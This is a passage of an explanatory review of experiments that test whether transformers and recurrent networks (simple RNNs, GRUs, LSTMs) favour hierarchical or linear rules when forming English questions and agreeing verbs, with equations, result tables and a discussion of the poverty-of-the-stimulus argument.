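# Do transformers, RNNs and LSTMs differ in their bias towards structure-dependent generalisation, and how can they be compared fairly?

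## Structure-dependent rules, the networks compared, and inductive bias

Structure-dependent generalisation means applying a grammatical rule to new sentences based on their phrases and clauses rather than word order alone. People do this when they speak, and linguists have argued since the 1960s about why. Artificial neural networks now learn grammar from text, and researchers want to know whether the main designs, recurrent networks and transformers, differ in how strongly they are biased towards structure-dependent rules. The usual test case is the English yes/no question.

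The statement *the newts who don't fly do see my yak* has two auxiliary verbs. *Don't*, the fourth word, belongs to the relative clause *who don't fly*, and *do*, the sixth, belongs to the main clause. An English speaker forms the question by moving one of these verbs to the front.

Under the linear rule, the speaker fronts the first auxiliary. Counting from the left, that is *don't*, and the result is *don't the newts who fly do see my yak?*, which is not English. Under the hierarchical rule, the speaker fronts the main clause's auxiliary. To find it one has to group the words first: *the newts who don't fly* is a single noun phrase, the subject, and the auxiliary of the main verb *see* comes right after it. Fronting that *do* gives *do the newts who don't fly see my yak?*

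McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) made up this sentence and many thousands like it for *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, and named the two rules MOVE-FIRST and MOVE-MAIN. The sentences use odd-sounding forms such as *do see* instead of *see* so that the auxiliary is already in place and forming the question only requires moving it.

A hierarchical, or structure-dependent, rule refers to phrases and clauses, while a linear rule refers only to word order. Fronting the first auxiliary is one of many linear rules. In *The Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, Lasnik and Lidz (2016) reprint the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1968 list of operations that are easy to state but that, he held, no human language uses: swapping the first and last words, arranging the words by length, and moving the leftmost *will* to the front. The contrast also arises outside questions, as in verb agreement. In the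 present tense, the verb in *my zebra by the yaks swam* becomes *swims* if it agrees with the subject, *zebra*, and *swim* if it agrees with the nearest noun, *yaks*.

### Where the rules agree and where they part

For many sentences the two rules yield the same question, and the experiments depend on this.

| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule | Where the question appears |
|---|---|---|---|
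| the newts do see my yak by the zebra | do the newts see my yak by the zebra? | the same | training, validation and in-distribution sets |
| the newts do see my yak who does fly | do the newts see my yak who does fly? | the same | training, validation and in-distribution sets |
| the newts who don't fly do see my yak | don't the newts who fly do see my yak? | do the newts who don't fly see my yak? | generalisation set |

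The network learns from an ambiguous training set, in which every question fits both rules. During training, the experimenter checks progress on a validation set, usually to decide when to stop. The in-distribution test set holds new examples of the same kinds as those in training. A high score on it shows that the network has learned the task. The generalisation set holds the sentence type for which the two rules give different answers. McCoy and colleagues used 100,000 training examples and 10,000 in each of the other sets, all from a small artificial grammar with a 75-word vocabulary.

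Each input in their data ended with a marker indicating whether the output should be a question or a copy of the statement. The copying examples included statements with a relative clause on the subject, like *the newts who don't fly do see my yak*, but the training data did not include the corresponding questions.

### Three recurrent networks

Simple RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs are recurrent networks: they take in one word at a time and carry a state, a list of numbers of fixed length, from each word to the next. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, set their equations side by side. In all of them $x_t$ is the list of numbers that stands for word $t$, and $h_t$ is the state after that word. The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $b$ are the weights, which training adjusts and which stay the same from word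 to word. The simple RNN has one line:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

For the newt sentence the network computes $h_1$ from *the*, then $h_2$ from *newts* and $h_1$, and so on. The function tanh keeps every entry between −1 and 1. With the full stop and the final marker the input has eleven items, so any information the state holds about *newts* has to last through nine more updates, each mixing in a new item, before the network can begin the question. The state stays the same size however long the sentence is, and in McCoy and colleagues' networks it had 256 entries.

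The GRU (gated recurrent unit) adds gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state to keep:

$$z_t = \sigma(W^z x_t + U^z h_{t-1} + b^z)$$
$$r_t = \sigma(W^r x_t + U^r h_{t-1} + b^r)$$
$$n_t = \tanh(W^n x_t + U^n (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b^n)$$
$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot n_t$$

Here $\sigma$ maps each value to between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Suppose one entry of the state marks the subject as plural. If $z_t$ stays near 1 for that entry during *who don't fly*, the mark reaches *do* almost unchanged, which is much harder to achieve in a simple RNN. The last line is a weighted average of the old state and a candidate $n_t$. Both lie between −1 and 1, so the new state does too. When $z_t$ is 0 and $r_t$ is 1, the GRU becomes a simple RNN.

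The LSTM (long short-term memory) carries a second list, the cell state $c_t$, and has separate gates for forgetting ($f_t$), for input ($i_t$) and for output ($o_t$); $n_t$ is again the candidate:

$$f_t = \sigma(W^f x_t + U^f h_{t-1} + b^f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W^i x_t + U^i h_{t-1} + b^i)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W^o x_t + U^o h_{t-1} + b^o)$$
$$n_t = \tanh(W^n x_t + U^n h_{t-1} + b^n)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot n_t$$
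$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The GRU and the LSTM, though often treated as interchangeable, update $c_t$ differently. In the GRU the two weights must add up to 1. In the LSTM $f_t$ and $i_t$ can both be close to 1 at once, and then the cell adds the candidate to what it already holds. If the candidate for some entry is also close to 1 at every word, that entry is about 4 at *don't* and about 6 at *do*, and it can grow without limit. This lets an LSTM count, whereas Weiss and colleagues showed that a GRU or a simple RNN working at finite precision can count only within a limited range. McCoy and colleagues suggested that this might affect the choice of rule, because counting words amounts to tracking their linear positions, and a network that does so may learn a linear rule more easily.

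### The transformer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced a network with no recurrent state. The transformer keeps a separate vector for each word and revises all of these vectors in a series of layers. In each layer a position draws on other positions directly, through attention. For a single position with vector $e$, and context words with vectors $e_t$, Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, write the computation as follows:

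$$q = W_q e + b_q, \quad k_t = W_k e_t + b_k, \quad v_t = W_v e_t + b_v$$
$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q^\top k_t / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q^\top k_u / \sqrt{d})}, \quad \tilde{v} = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t$$

Let the current position be *do*. The network computes a query $q$ from it, and a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$ from every word in its context. The product of the query and a key, scaled using the query's length $d$, measures how well they match. The fraction turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. If the query from *do* matches the key of *newts* best, then most of the output at *do* comes from *newts*, in one step, however long the relative clause between them. Vaswani and colleagues described this as a difference in path length, which is constant for attention and grows in proportion to sentence length for a recurrent layer. The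 transformer layer then adds the output to $e$ and passes the result through a small feed-forward network, applied to each position separately. The original model had six such layers in its encoder and six in its decoder, and ran eight sets of attention weights, or heads, in parallel.

Attention alone does not depend on word order, so shuffling the words leaves the weighted average the same. A transformer therefore adds to each word's vector a second vector that encodes the word's position, which is fourth for *don't* and sixth for *do*. A recurrent network does not need position vectors because it processes the words in order.

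No term in any of these equations stands for a phrase or a clause. If one of the four networks fronts the main clause's auxiliary, training must have produced weights that track either the sentence's structure or something that coincides with it on the test sentences.

### Encoder-decoder and decoder-only arrangements

Researchers connect these components in two main ways. In an encoder-decoder network, the encoder processes the whole statement, and the decoder then produces the question word by word. In the plainest recurrent version, the decoder receives only the encoder's final state, so 256 numbers must represent the entire newt sentence. Many recurrent networks ease this bottleneck with attention, which gives the decoder a weighted sum of all the encoder's states. Recurrent networks can therefore also have direct access to earlier positions, but only the transformer does without recurrence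 altogether.

In a transformer encoder, attention runs in both directions, so the vector for *newts* can use information from *do*, which comes four words later. The decoder uses the encoder's vectors and the words of the question it has already produced.

A decoder-only network has one part, which processes the statement, the marker and the question as a single sequence. Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. At *newts* the network has access only to *the newts*, so it can't work out anything about the main clause before it reaches *do*. The large GPT models have this form, and a recurrent network that predicts the next word has the same limit. Decoder-only networks typically learn to predict every next word, whereas encoder-decoder networks typically learn to predict only the words of the output.

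### Inductive bias, capacity and absorbed knowledge

When a training set is consistent with more than one rule, the rule a network adopts depends on its inductive bias. The term goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than strict consistency with the training examples. In his account, reproduced in *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), the examples always leave many possible generalisations open. One of these sticks exactly to the examples, but it makes no predictions about anything else. A learner needs bias in this sense to generalise at all, so it is not a defect.

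McCoy and colleagues illustrate inductive bias with a made-up word. Someone points to a blue triangle and calls it a *blick*. A learner biased towards shape will take the word to mean "triangle", and one biased towards colour will take it to mean "blue object". Both meanings fit the example. *Meta-Learning the Inductive Biases of Simple Neural Circuits* (2022) states that the concept has no rigorous definition. In practice, researchers infer a network's bias from its behaviour on the generalisation set.

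The bias that such a test reveals need not come from the equations above, because the size of the state, the learning rate and chance can also affect it. A number called the random seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples, so two copies of one LSTM with different seeds are different learners. For this reason, McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of each architecture and reported the median. A claim that LSTMs in general prefer a certain rule needs evidence from many runs.

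A network's capacity, as distinct from its bias, is what it could compute with suitable weights, whether or not training finds them. McCoy and colleagues tested both in a GRU without attention. When trained on the ambiguous set, the GRU almost always fronted the first auxiliary. Its median first-word accuracy, the share of test questions that began with the auxiliary the hierarchical rule predicts, was 1 per cent. Fresh copies trained on questions that only the hierarchical rule could explain reached 100 per cent. Other copies learned the linear rule equally well from questions that only it could explain. The GRU therefore has the capacity for both rules but is biased towards the linear one when the training data fit both.

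The third thing to keep separate is what a network has already learned from a large body of text. Encoder-decoder transformers that start from random weights and train only on ambiguous questions have tended to adopt the linear rule. *How to Plant Trees in LMs* (Mueller and Linzen, 2023) contrasts them with versions of T5, a transformer of the same general design, that had already trained on about 34 billion words of web text. After further training on ambiguous questions, some of these follow the hierarchical rule. The equations are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the text.

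Mueller and Linzen count such prior training as a source of inductive bias, which Mitchell's definition allows. But this means that a pre-trained network's preference reveals little about the effect of its architecture alone. For this reason, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained the transformers in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* from scratch on artificial sentences.

### The argument from the poverty of the stimulus

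Linguists care which rule a network adopts because of an argument about children. Chomsky called it the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, and Lasnik and Lidz give it in five steps that they credit to Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*. For yes/no questions the steps run:

1. Speakers of English come to know the hierarchical rule.
2. The sentences that children hear fit the hierarchical rule and also at least one rival, such as the linear rule.
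3. Some possible sentences would tell the rivals apart. *Do the newts who don't fly see my yak?* is one, because the linear rule cannot produce it.
4. Children do not hear such sentences, or hear too few to learn from.
5. Therefore experience does not determine which rule children adopt, and something internal to the learner does.

Chomsky made the case with the sentence *The dog that is in the corner is hungry*. In 1971 he predicted that a child who had never heard a relevant example would still form the right question at the first attempt, and would never say *Is the dog that in the corner is hungry?* Psychologists later tested this prediction with children. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that no sane person would propose the linear rule. Chomsky agreed, but replied that this was part of what needed explaining.

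Pullum and Scholz also state the argument as a strict deduction. They assume that infants learn language either from data alone, by the methods used to learn anything else, or with the help of inborn information about language. Learners who rely on data alone cannot learn things for which they lack crucial evidence. The one empirical premise is that infants do learn such things, and the argument concludes that they must learn with the help of inborn information. To support this premise for a particular rule, Pullum and Scholz require a linguist to describe exactly what speakers know, identify the missing sentences, and show that learning from data would be impossible without them, that children do not encounter them, and that children acquire the knowledge anyway.

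The missing sentences are indispensable only if a learner cannot infer the hierarchical rule from other sentences. Questions like the one in step 3 are direct evidence for the rule. Other sentences from which a learner might infer it, such as statements in which a verb agrees with a distant subject, are indirect evidence. Step 4 concerns direct evidence, but the conclusion in step 5 also requires indirect evidence to be insufficient.

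Versions of the argument also differ in how much they conclude. Step 5 as it stands requires only that the learner have some bias, which by Mitchell's reasoning is true of every learner that generalises. Nativists, who hold that people are born with knowledge specific to language, draw the stronger conclusion that the bias must be specific to language (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026, *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*). Neural networks can help test this stronger conclusion, because an experimenter can build a training set in which steps 2 and 4 hold by construction and train different learners on it. A simple RNN or a transformer starts with no information about clauses. If one of them reliably adopted the hierarchical rule from such a set, a bias that is not specific to language would have been enough.

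## The ambiguous-training test and its first results

In 2001 John Lewis and Jeffrey Elman trained a simple RNN to predict each next word of artificial English statements and questions, leaving out every question whose subject contained a relative clause. They tested it on questions such as *Is the bird that is singing lonely?* The network predicted an auxiliary after *that* and did not predict another after the relative clause, as the hierarchical rule requires.

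Frank and Mathis (2007), in *Transformational Networks*, doubted that this bore on Chomsky's argument. The two rules differ in how they relate a question to its statement, and a network that predicts the next word does not need to relate them. There was also a simpler explanation. Statistics on adjacent pairs of words are enough to favour *Is the bird that is singing lonely?* over *Is the bird that singing is lonely?*, but they stop being enough when the range of sentences widens slightly. Frank and Mathis therefore had their network turn statements into questions. A marker at the end of the input indicated whether to copy the statement or make it a question, and later experiments kept this marker.

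### The training set and the withheld sentence type

The experimenters withheld from training all questions formed from statements with a relative clause on the subject. Half of Frank and Mathis's 100,000 training examples were copying examples and half were questions, and the sentences averaged five or six words. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, kept this design and published the grammar behind their sentences. In this grammar, a noun phrase is a determiner and a noun, optionally followed by a prepositional phrase (*by the zebra*) or a relative clause (*who will sleep*). These modifiers never contain further modifiers, so the language is finite, but its 66-word vocabulary still allows more than $10^{15}$ sentences. The training set contained 120,000 of them.

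The copying examples let a network encounter relative clauses on subjects without showing it how to form questions from those sentences. A network that had never processed *the newt who will sleep can confuse my yak* could reasonably treat such clauses as impossible, and its failure to form a question from one would then show little about its choice of rule. Prepositional phrases vary the position of the auxiliary, which is the third word in *my zebras do read* but the sixth in *my zebras by the yak do read*, so a network cannot learn to front whatever word comes third.

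### Scoring by the first word

Frank and Mathis's network formed questions of the trained types almost perfectly, apart from swapping some words for others of the same class. On the withheld type it never produced the right question, even when they ignored such swaps. Most of its outputs were well-formed questions of a type it had learned, and they usually kept either a run of words from the input or the input's length. Neither rule yields questions like these. Frank and Mathis suspected that the network had learned restrictions on the form of its outputs, and that these blocked the correct question whichever rule it had otherwise learned.

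They therefore looked only at the first word. For *A boy who can love some lizards must cough*, the hierarchical rule predicts *must* and the linear rule predicts *can*. Across 161 such sentences, the network gave the correct auxiliary an average probability of 0.45, but the probability was close to zero whenever the correct auxiliary was *can*. It was also low when the relative clause had a verb without an auxiliary, as in *a boy who loves some lizards can cough*. Neither rule predicts that the choice should depend on particular words. Frank and Mathis concluded that the network learned some structure but could not ignore irrelevant features of word order, and that Chomsky's argument still held.

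First-word accuracy became the standard measure. To make it informative, McCoy and colleagues left out sentences in which the two auxiliaries were the same or only one agreed with the subject. For example, given *my yak who the seals do amuse doesn't giggle*, a network could put *doesn't* first simply because *yak* is singular.

First-word accuracy is a lenient measure because it ignores the rest of the output. In the 2018 experiments, the one architecture that usually began with the main clause's auxiliary was a GRU with attention. Only 3 per cent of its outputs fronted that auxiliary, deleted it from its original position and left the other auxiliary alone. In 21 per cent it fronted the right auxiliary but deleted nothing, as in *could his newt who can giggle could swim?* Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama found in 1987 that children learning English often make this mistake. In another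 24 per cent it fronted the main clause's auxiliary but deleted the one in the relative clause, as in *could his newt who giggle could swim?* Crain and Nakayama never observed a child doing that, and it follows neither the hierarchical rule nor the linear one. A high first-word score therefore shows which auxiliary the network selected, but is weaker evidence that it learned the whole hierarchical rule.

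### Three recurrent units and three kinds of attention

In 2020, McCoy and colleagues tested the simple RNN, the GRU and the LSTM in three versions each, with no attention, location-based attention or content-based attention. With location-based attention, the decoder computes the weights on the encoder's states from its own previous state and its last output word, without using the contents of the encoder's states. With content-based attention, it computes the weights by comparing its previous state with each of the encoder's states.

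McCoy and colleagues checked each of the 100 copies of a network on the validation set after every 1,000 batches of five examples. Training ran for at least 30,000 batches and ended once three checks in a row had shown no improvement. The table gives median scores, where 1.00 is perfect. The last column is for a second task, changing the tense of a verb.

| Network | Attention | Question task: full-sentence accuracy, in-distribution test | Question task: first-word accuracy, generalisation set | Tense task: main-verb accuracy, generalisation set |
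|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN | none | 0.00 | not interpretable | not interpretable |
| Simple RNN | location-based | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Simple RNN | content-based | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| GRU | none | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| GRU | location-based | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| GRU | content-based | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| LSTM | none | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| LSTM | location-based | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
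| LSTM | content-based | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The simple RNN without attention never learned the task, mostly because it confused words of the same class, so its results can't show a bias towards either rule. The other networks almost always began their questions with one of the two auxiliaries in the input, so a score near zero indicates the linear rule.

On questions, the LSTM generalised linearly regardless of its attention mechanism. The GRU's median score varied from 0.01 to 0.78 depending only on attention. The effect was reversed in simple RNNs, where content-based attention gave the higher score. Architecture clearly matters here, but these results don't allow a simple ranking of GRUs and simple RNNs. First-word accuracy also varied between runs, from 0.17 to 0.90 among simple RNNs with content-based attention.

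The GRU with location-based attention generalised most hierarchically on questions, but it did worst on the in-distribution test among the networks that learned the task. Its hierarchical preference still seems stable. In the 2018 experiments, the GRU with attention also used location-based attention, with a learning rate ten times higher, and it was the only one of six architectures that strongly preferred the main clause's auxiliary.

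### Clues elsewhere in the data, and inside the networks

The 2018 experiments also compared two versions of the language. In one, the auxiliaries were *can*, *could*, *will* and *would*, which have the same form with any subject. In the other, they were *do*, *don't*, *does* and *doesn't*, which agree with their subjects. In a statement like *the walruses that the newt does confuse do high_five your peacocks*, *do* agrees with the distant *walruses* rather than the nearer *newt*, which is indirect evidence for the hierarchical rule. All six architectures chose the main clause's auxiliary significantly more often after training on the version with agreement, though the GRU without attention and most copies of the two LSTMs still fronted the first auxiliary nearly every time.

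McCoy and colleagues then trained one simple classifier to identify the main clause's auxiliary from the encoder's final state and another to identify the sentence's fourth word, which has a fixed linear position but no fixed grammatical role. Both classifiers succeeded on the LSTMs and on the GRU without attention. These networks fronted the wrong auxiliary even though their final states encoded the right one. On the GRU with attention, the classifier for the main auxiliary succeeded but the one for the fourth word did poorly. McCoy and colleagues suggested that this GRU generalised better because it ignored linear information, which all the other GRUs and LSTMs encoded. The suggestion fits Frank and Mathis's diagnosis of the simple RNN, but it is tentative, because a decoder with attention can also use the encoder's earlier states, which the classifiers did not cover.

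### The second task: changing the tense

A network might front the main clause's auxiliary because of something specific to questions, such as which words often occur together in them. A general bias towards hierarchical rules should also appear in other constructions. The 2020 study therefore added a verb-agreement task, in which the network either copies a past-tense sentence or turns it into the present tense. From *my zebra by the yaks swam*, the hierarchical rule gives *swims* and the linear rule gives *swim*. The training examples fit both rules. Main-verb accuracy is the share of generalisation-set outputs with the correct form of the main verb.

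Every sequential network that learned the tense task adopted the linear rule, with median scores between 0.00 and 0.04. The GRU that scored 0.78 on questions scored 0.00 on tense. McCoy and colleagues inferred from this inconsistency that none of the sequential networks has a general hierarchical bias, but said they did not know what bias had produced the two high scores on questions. The tense results are much more uniform than the question results and are the main evidence for the paper's conclusion.

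### Bounding the LSTM's cell state

The gap between GRUs and LSTMs called for an explanation. McCoy and colleagues tested the idea that it comes from the LSTM's ability to count words. They changed the update of the cell state so that its two weights always add up to 1, as they do in a GRU:

$$c_t = \frac{f_t}{f_t + i_t} \odot c_{t-1} + \frac{i_t}{f_t + i_t} \odot n_t$$

If an entry starts at 0, with both gates fully open and a candidate value of 1 at every word, each update in the bounded version averages the old value with 1. The entry reaches about 0.94 at the fourth word and 0.98 at the sixth, so the two positions are hard to tell apart. In the ordinary LSTM, it reaches 4 and 6. McCoy and colleagues also made the reverse change to the GRU, giving it a separate input gate so that its state could grow.

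Both changes had the predicted effect in networks with location-based attention. Bounding the LSTM raised its median first-word accuracy from 0.05 to 0.43, and removing the bound from the GRU lowered its score from 0.78 to 0.54. So the bound explains part of the difference between the GRU and the LSTM, but it can't explain all of it, because the unbounded GRU still scored far above the unbounded LSTM, and the bounded LSTM still fronted the first auxiliary more often than not. The experiment also doesn't show whether the networks were actually counting, because it changed what the state could hold but didn't measure what the networks used it for.

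### Networks built around a tree

McCoy and colleagues next tried architectures designed to favour hierarchical rules. The first, the ordered-neurons LSTM, receives no information about phrases. It orders the entries of its cell state and lets each entry change no more than those before it, so that later entries can keep information over longer stretches of the sentence. This was meant to produce something like a parse tree, a diagram of how words group into phrases. The model scored 0.05 on both questions and tense, about the same as an ordinary LSTM.

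The second was a tree-structured GRU, which receives the correct parse tree of every sentence. Its encoder follows the tree instead of reading from left to right. For *my yak does giggle*, it combines the vectors for *my* and *yak* into a subject vector and those for *does* and *giggle* into a predicate vector, and continues up the tree until one vector represents the whole sentence. The decoder works in reverse, splitting one vector at the top of the tree into two, splitting those in turn, and producing a word at the end of each branch.

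The network with a tree-structured encoder and decoder scored 0.99 on questions and 0.94 on tense, and was the only one to adopt the hierarchical rule on both tasks. It also got every word right in 69 per cent of the withheld questions, while every other network scored close to zero on this stricter measure. The decoder seems to matter more than the encoder. A tree-structured encoder with a sequential decoder scored only 0.13 on questions. A sequential encoder with a tree-structured decoder scored 0.90 but failed the in-distribution test completely, so its score is hard to interpret.

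Tree-structured computation biases the network towards the hierarchical rule, but suitable data can override this bias. When McCoy and colleagues trained the same network on examples that only the linear rule could explain, it learned that rule as well as it had learned the hierarchical rule from examples that required it.

But the tree-structured GRU differed from the sequential GRU both in computing along a tree and in having correct information about each sentence's phrases. McCoy and colleagues ran two control experiments to separate these differences. In the first, they marked the phrases with brackets in the sequential GRU's input and target output. In the second, they gave the tree-structured GRU incorrect trees, in which each word combines with everything to its right.

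| Network, without attention | Information about phrases | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential GRU | none | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Sequential GRU | correct brackets in the text | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Tree-structured GRU | the wrong trees | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Tree-structured GRU | the correct trees | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Brackets made no difference on tense. They helped on questions, but the networks still mostly followed the linear rule. A tree of the wrong shape was almost useless. A network therefore needed both a computation organised around phrases and the right phrases. Because those phrases have to be supplied, the result does not show how a learner could get from plain sentences to the hierarchical rule. McCoy and colleagues acknowledged that this problem applies to children, and suggested that a child might find the phrases through rhythm and intonation or through meaning.

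Another experiment tested whether a network would carry the hierarchical rule over from one construction to another. McCoy and colleagues trained a GRU without attention on both tasks at once, leaving one ambiguous and making the other unambiguously hierarchical. When the question task was ambiguous, the score rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. When the tense task was ambiguous, it rose from 0.04 to 0.17, and to 0.99 once the tense sentences also contained auxiliaries. McCoy and colleagues thought this last result was probably not real transfer, because the question data include copying examples such as *my zebras by the yak do read*, in which the verb agrees with the distant subject, as the tense task requires.

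They concluded that human-like generalisation of syntax seems to require syntactic structure in the architecture, at least for learning from text alone. They also cautioned that people may apply what they learn from one construction to others more readily than networks do, that children may hear some of the decisive questions after all, and that the networks' training data left out cues children have, such as intonation and the situation in which someone speaks.

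### Transformers on four tasks

None of these networks was a transformer. Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, ran the same test on transformers, GRUs and LSTMs, with ten runs of each network. They tested the recurrent networks without attention and with each of two types of content-based attention. The transformer had three layers, four attention heads and vectors of 128 entries, while the recurrent networks had one layer and vectors of 256 entries. They trained all the networks for up to 100 passes through the data, with early stopping.

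On questions, the transformer's median first-word accuracy was 0.03 per cent, the lowest of any network, and it hardly varied between runs. The result was similar when Petty and Frank changed the learning rate. The best recurrent network, a GRU with one of the two types of attention, had a median of 32.9 per cent. On tense, the transformer followed the linear rule, as the recurrent networks did.

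The third task was to make a sentence negative. In *the bird will sing because the cat will swim*, *not* belongs after the first auxiliary, which is also the main clause's auxiliary. In *because the cat will swim the bird will sing*, the hierarchical rule still puts *not* in the main clause, while the linear rule puts it after the first auxiliary, in the *because* clause. Petty and Frank left the negatives of sentences that begin with a subordinate clause out of the training data, and every network then placed *not* by the linear rule.

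In the fourth task, the networks translated sentences into a simple logical notation. For *the boy by the king sees himself* the correct translation is SEE(BOY, BOY) ∧ BY(BOY, KING), because *himself* refers to the subject. A network that links *himself* to the nearest noun before the verb would instead give SEE(BOY, KING) as the first part. The training data included sentences with *himself* and sentences with a prepositional phrase on the subject, but none with both. Transformers and GRUs overwhelmingly chose the nearest noun. LSTMs varied, and those without attention gave the correct, hierarchical translation in a median of 65.8 per cent of cases.

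That last score conflicts with any fixed ranking of architectures. The LSTM without attention was almost entirely linear on questions in the 2020 study, but here it was the most hierarchical network. Petty and Frank's claim that transformers have an even stronger linear preference than comparable recurrent networks is well supported for questions and for *himself*. On negation and tense, all the networks failed, so there was little to compare. Their comparison also left out the simple RNN and the GRU with location-based attention, which had the two highest scores on questions among the sequential networks in the 2020 study. Petty and Frank concluded that when transformers do well on tests of syntax after training on large bodies of text, the text is the main reason.

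### From test scores to a claim about architectures

Later authors have mostly treated these results as conclusions about whole architectures. Mueller and Linzen summarised them as showing that LSTMs and transformers trained from scratch on such tasks do not generalise hierarchically. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), a study of small GPT-2 transformers, still cites the 2020 experiments for the claim that only tree-structured networks developed a hierarchical bias.

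DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, gave a more qualified summary. Across eleven follow-up studies, they found largely negative results except when networks were given correct parse trees, pre-trained on large bodies of text, trained on representations of meaning, or trained long after validation scores had levelled off. They then added another exception by attaching a stack, a memory from which the last item stored is the first to come out, to simple RNNs, LSTMs and transformers. One of these networks, trained only on plain sentences, got every word right in an average of 32 per cent of the withheld questions, compared with a typical 0 per cent in earlier work.

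The inference behind such verdicts starts from a score on the generalisation set and ends with a statement about how an architecture compares with people. A claim that is only about artificial sentences and does not mention people needs fewer assumptions. The full version needs all of the following premises:

1. **The training data fit both rules, and the test separates them.** If the data favour one rule, the score reflects the data. If some third rule gives the same answers as the hierarchical rule on the test sentences, a high score does not show that the network refers to phrases and clauses.
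2. **The training objective is not responsible.** The networks in these experiments learned to predict only the output sentence. The same architecture might adopt a different rule if it had to predict every word of the input as well.
3. **Training had finished, and runs agree.** Early stopping ends training when the in-distribution score levels off, and a network could still change its rule after that. The runs also have to be similar enough for a median to describe the architecture.
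4. **Each architecture had an equal chance.** Differences in size, depth, learning rate or type of attention could produce a difference in scores that has nothing to do with recurrence or its absence.
5. **The result carries over to natural language.** The networks learned from a few dozen words and from sentences without deeper nesting, while children hear a whole language.
6. **Failure to adopt a rule is not inability to learn it.** A low score shows a preference only if the network could have learned the hierarchical rule from examples that require it. Otherwise the score shows a limit on its capacity or on what training can find.
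7. **People generalise in the same way, and for the same reason.** A network has a human-like bias only if people, given data that leave both rules open, also choose the hierarchical one, and if they do so because of a comparable bias and not because they have other evidence.

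## Whether the training data leave both rules open and the test tells them apart

Every question in the standard training set fits both rules, but the copying examples can supply indirect evidence for structure. Many of the copied statements contain a centre-embedded clause, which sits inside the main clause and separates the subject from its verb. In *the newts who don't fly do see my yak*, for example, *who don't fly* separates *newts* from *do*. A network that has to predict every word of such a statement does better if it has learned that *do* agrees with *newts*, four words earlier. An experimenter can vary the copying examples without changing the questions.

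### Changing only the copying examples

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, ran this experiment on McCoy and colleagues' question data. They trained six-layer decoder-only transformers from scratch to predict every next word, with 50 random seeds for each training set. They used both centre-embedded statements and right-branching ones, in which a relative clause can only come at the end, as in *my unicorn does move the dogs that do wait*. All the networks learned the in-distribution task perfectly, but their results on the generalisation set depended on which kinds of statement they had copied.

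| Copying examples | Result on the generalisation set |
|---|---|
| none | no run adopted the hierarchical rule |
| only right-branching | no run adopted the hierarchical rule; accuracy about 25 per cent |
| almost all right-branching, 1 per cent centre-embedded | 0 per cent in every run, as the linear rule predicts |
| almost all centre-embedded, 1 per cent right-branching | hierarchical much less often than without the 1 per cent |
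| only centre-embedded | strong preference for the hierarchical rule |

The 25 per cent score in the second row is what a network would get by picking at random among *do*, *don't*, *does* and *doesn't*, whereas one that followed the linear rule would score 0. These networks had never met a clause attached to a subject and had no rule for it. In the third row, 1 per cent of the 50,000 copying examples, or 500 sentences, was enough to stop the guessing, and every run then fronted the first auxiliary. The questions were the same throughout and always fitted both rules, yet the same architecture adopted one rule or the other depending on statements it only had to copy. With more evenly mixed copying examples, runs with different seeds disagreed and some kept switching during training.

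The tense task allows a more direct manipulation, because centre-embedded sentences can be ambiguous there. *The keys that unlock the cabinets are here* fits both rules, since *keys* and *cabinets* are both plural. Qin and colleagues dropped the copying examples, kept the number of training sentences fixed and varied the share with a centre-embedded clause from 5 to 95 per cent. The other sentences had a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, as in *the keys to the cabinets are here*. At 5 per cent, most runs scored below chance on test sentences with a prepositional phrase and around chance on those with a clause. By 50 per cent, most runs chose the right verb form on both.

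Ahuja and colleagues found a matching difference when they removed the copying examples from the original data. Their transformers' accuracy dropped sharply on questions but hardly changed on tense. In the tense data, the training sentences already have the same structures as the test sentences, and only the mix of singular and plural nouns is new in the test.

Qin and colleagues explain the importance of centre embedding in terms of next-word prediction. In a right-branching statement the verb follows its subject closely, so statistics on adjacent words capture most of the agreement. A centre-embedded clause varies in length and has its own subject and verb, so the network has to track two dependencies at once. A tree lets it do this more compactly than storing every possible stretch of intervening words. This account applies to networks that predict the whole sequence. It is less clear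 that it applies to an encoder-decoder network, which can copy a statement word for word without working out its agreement.

### How many kinds of sentence the data contain

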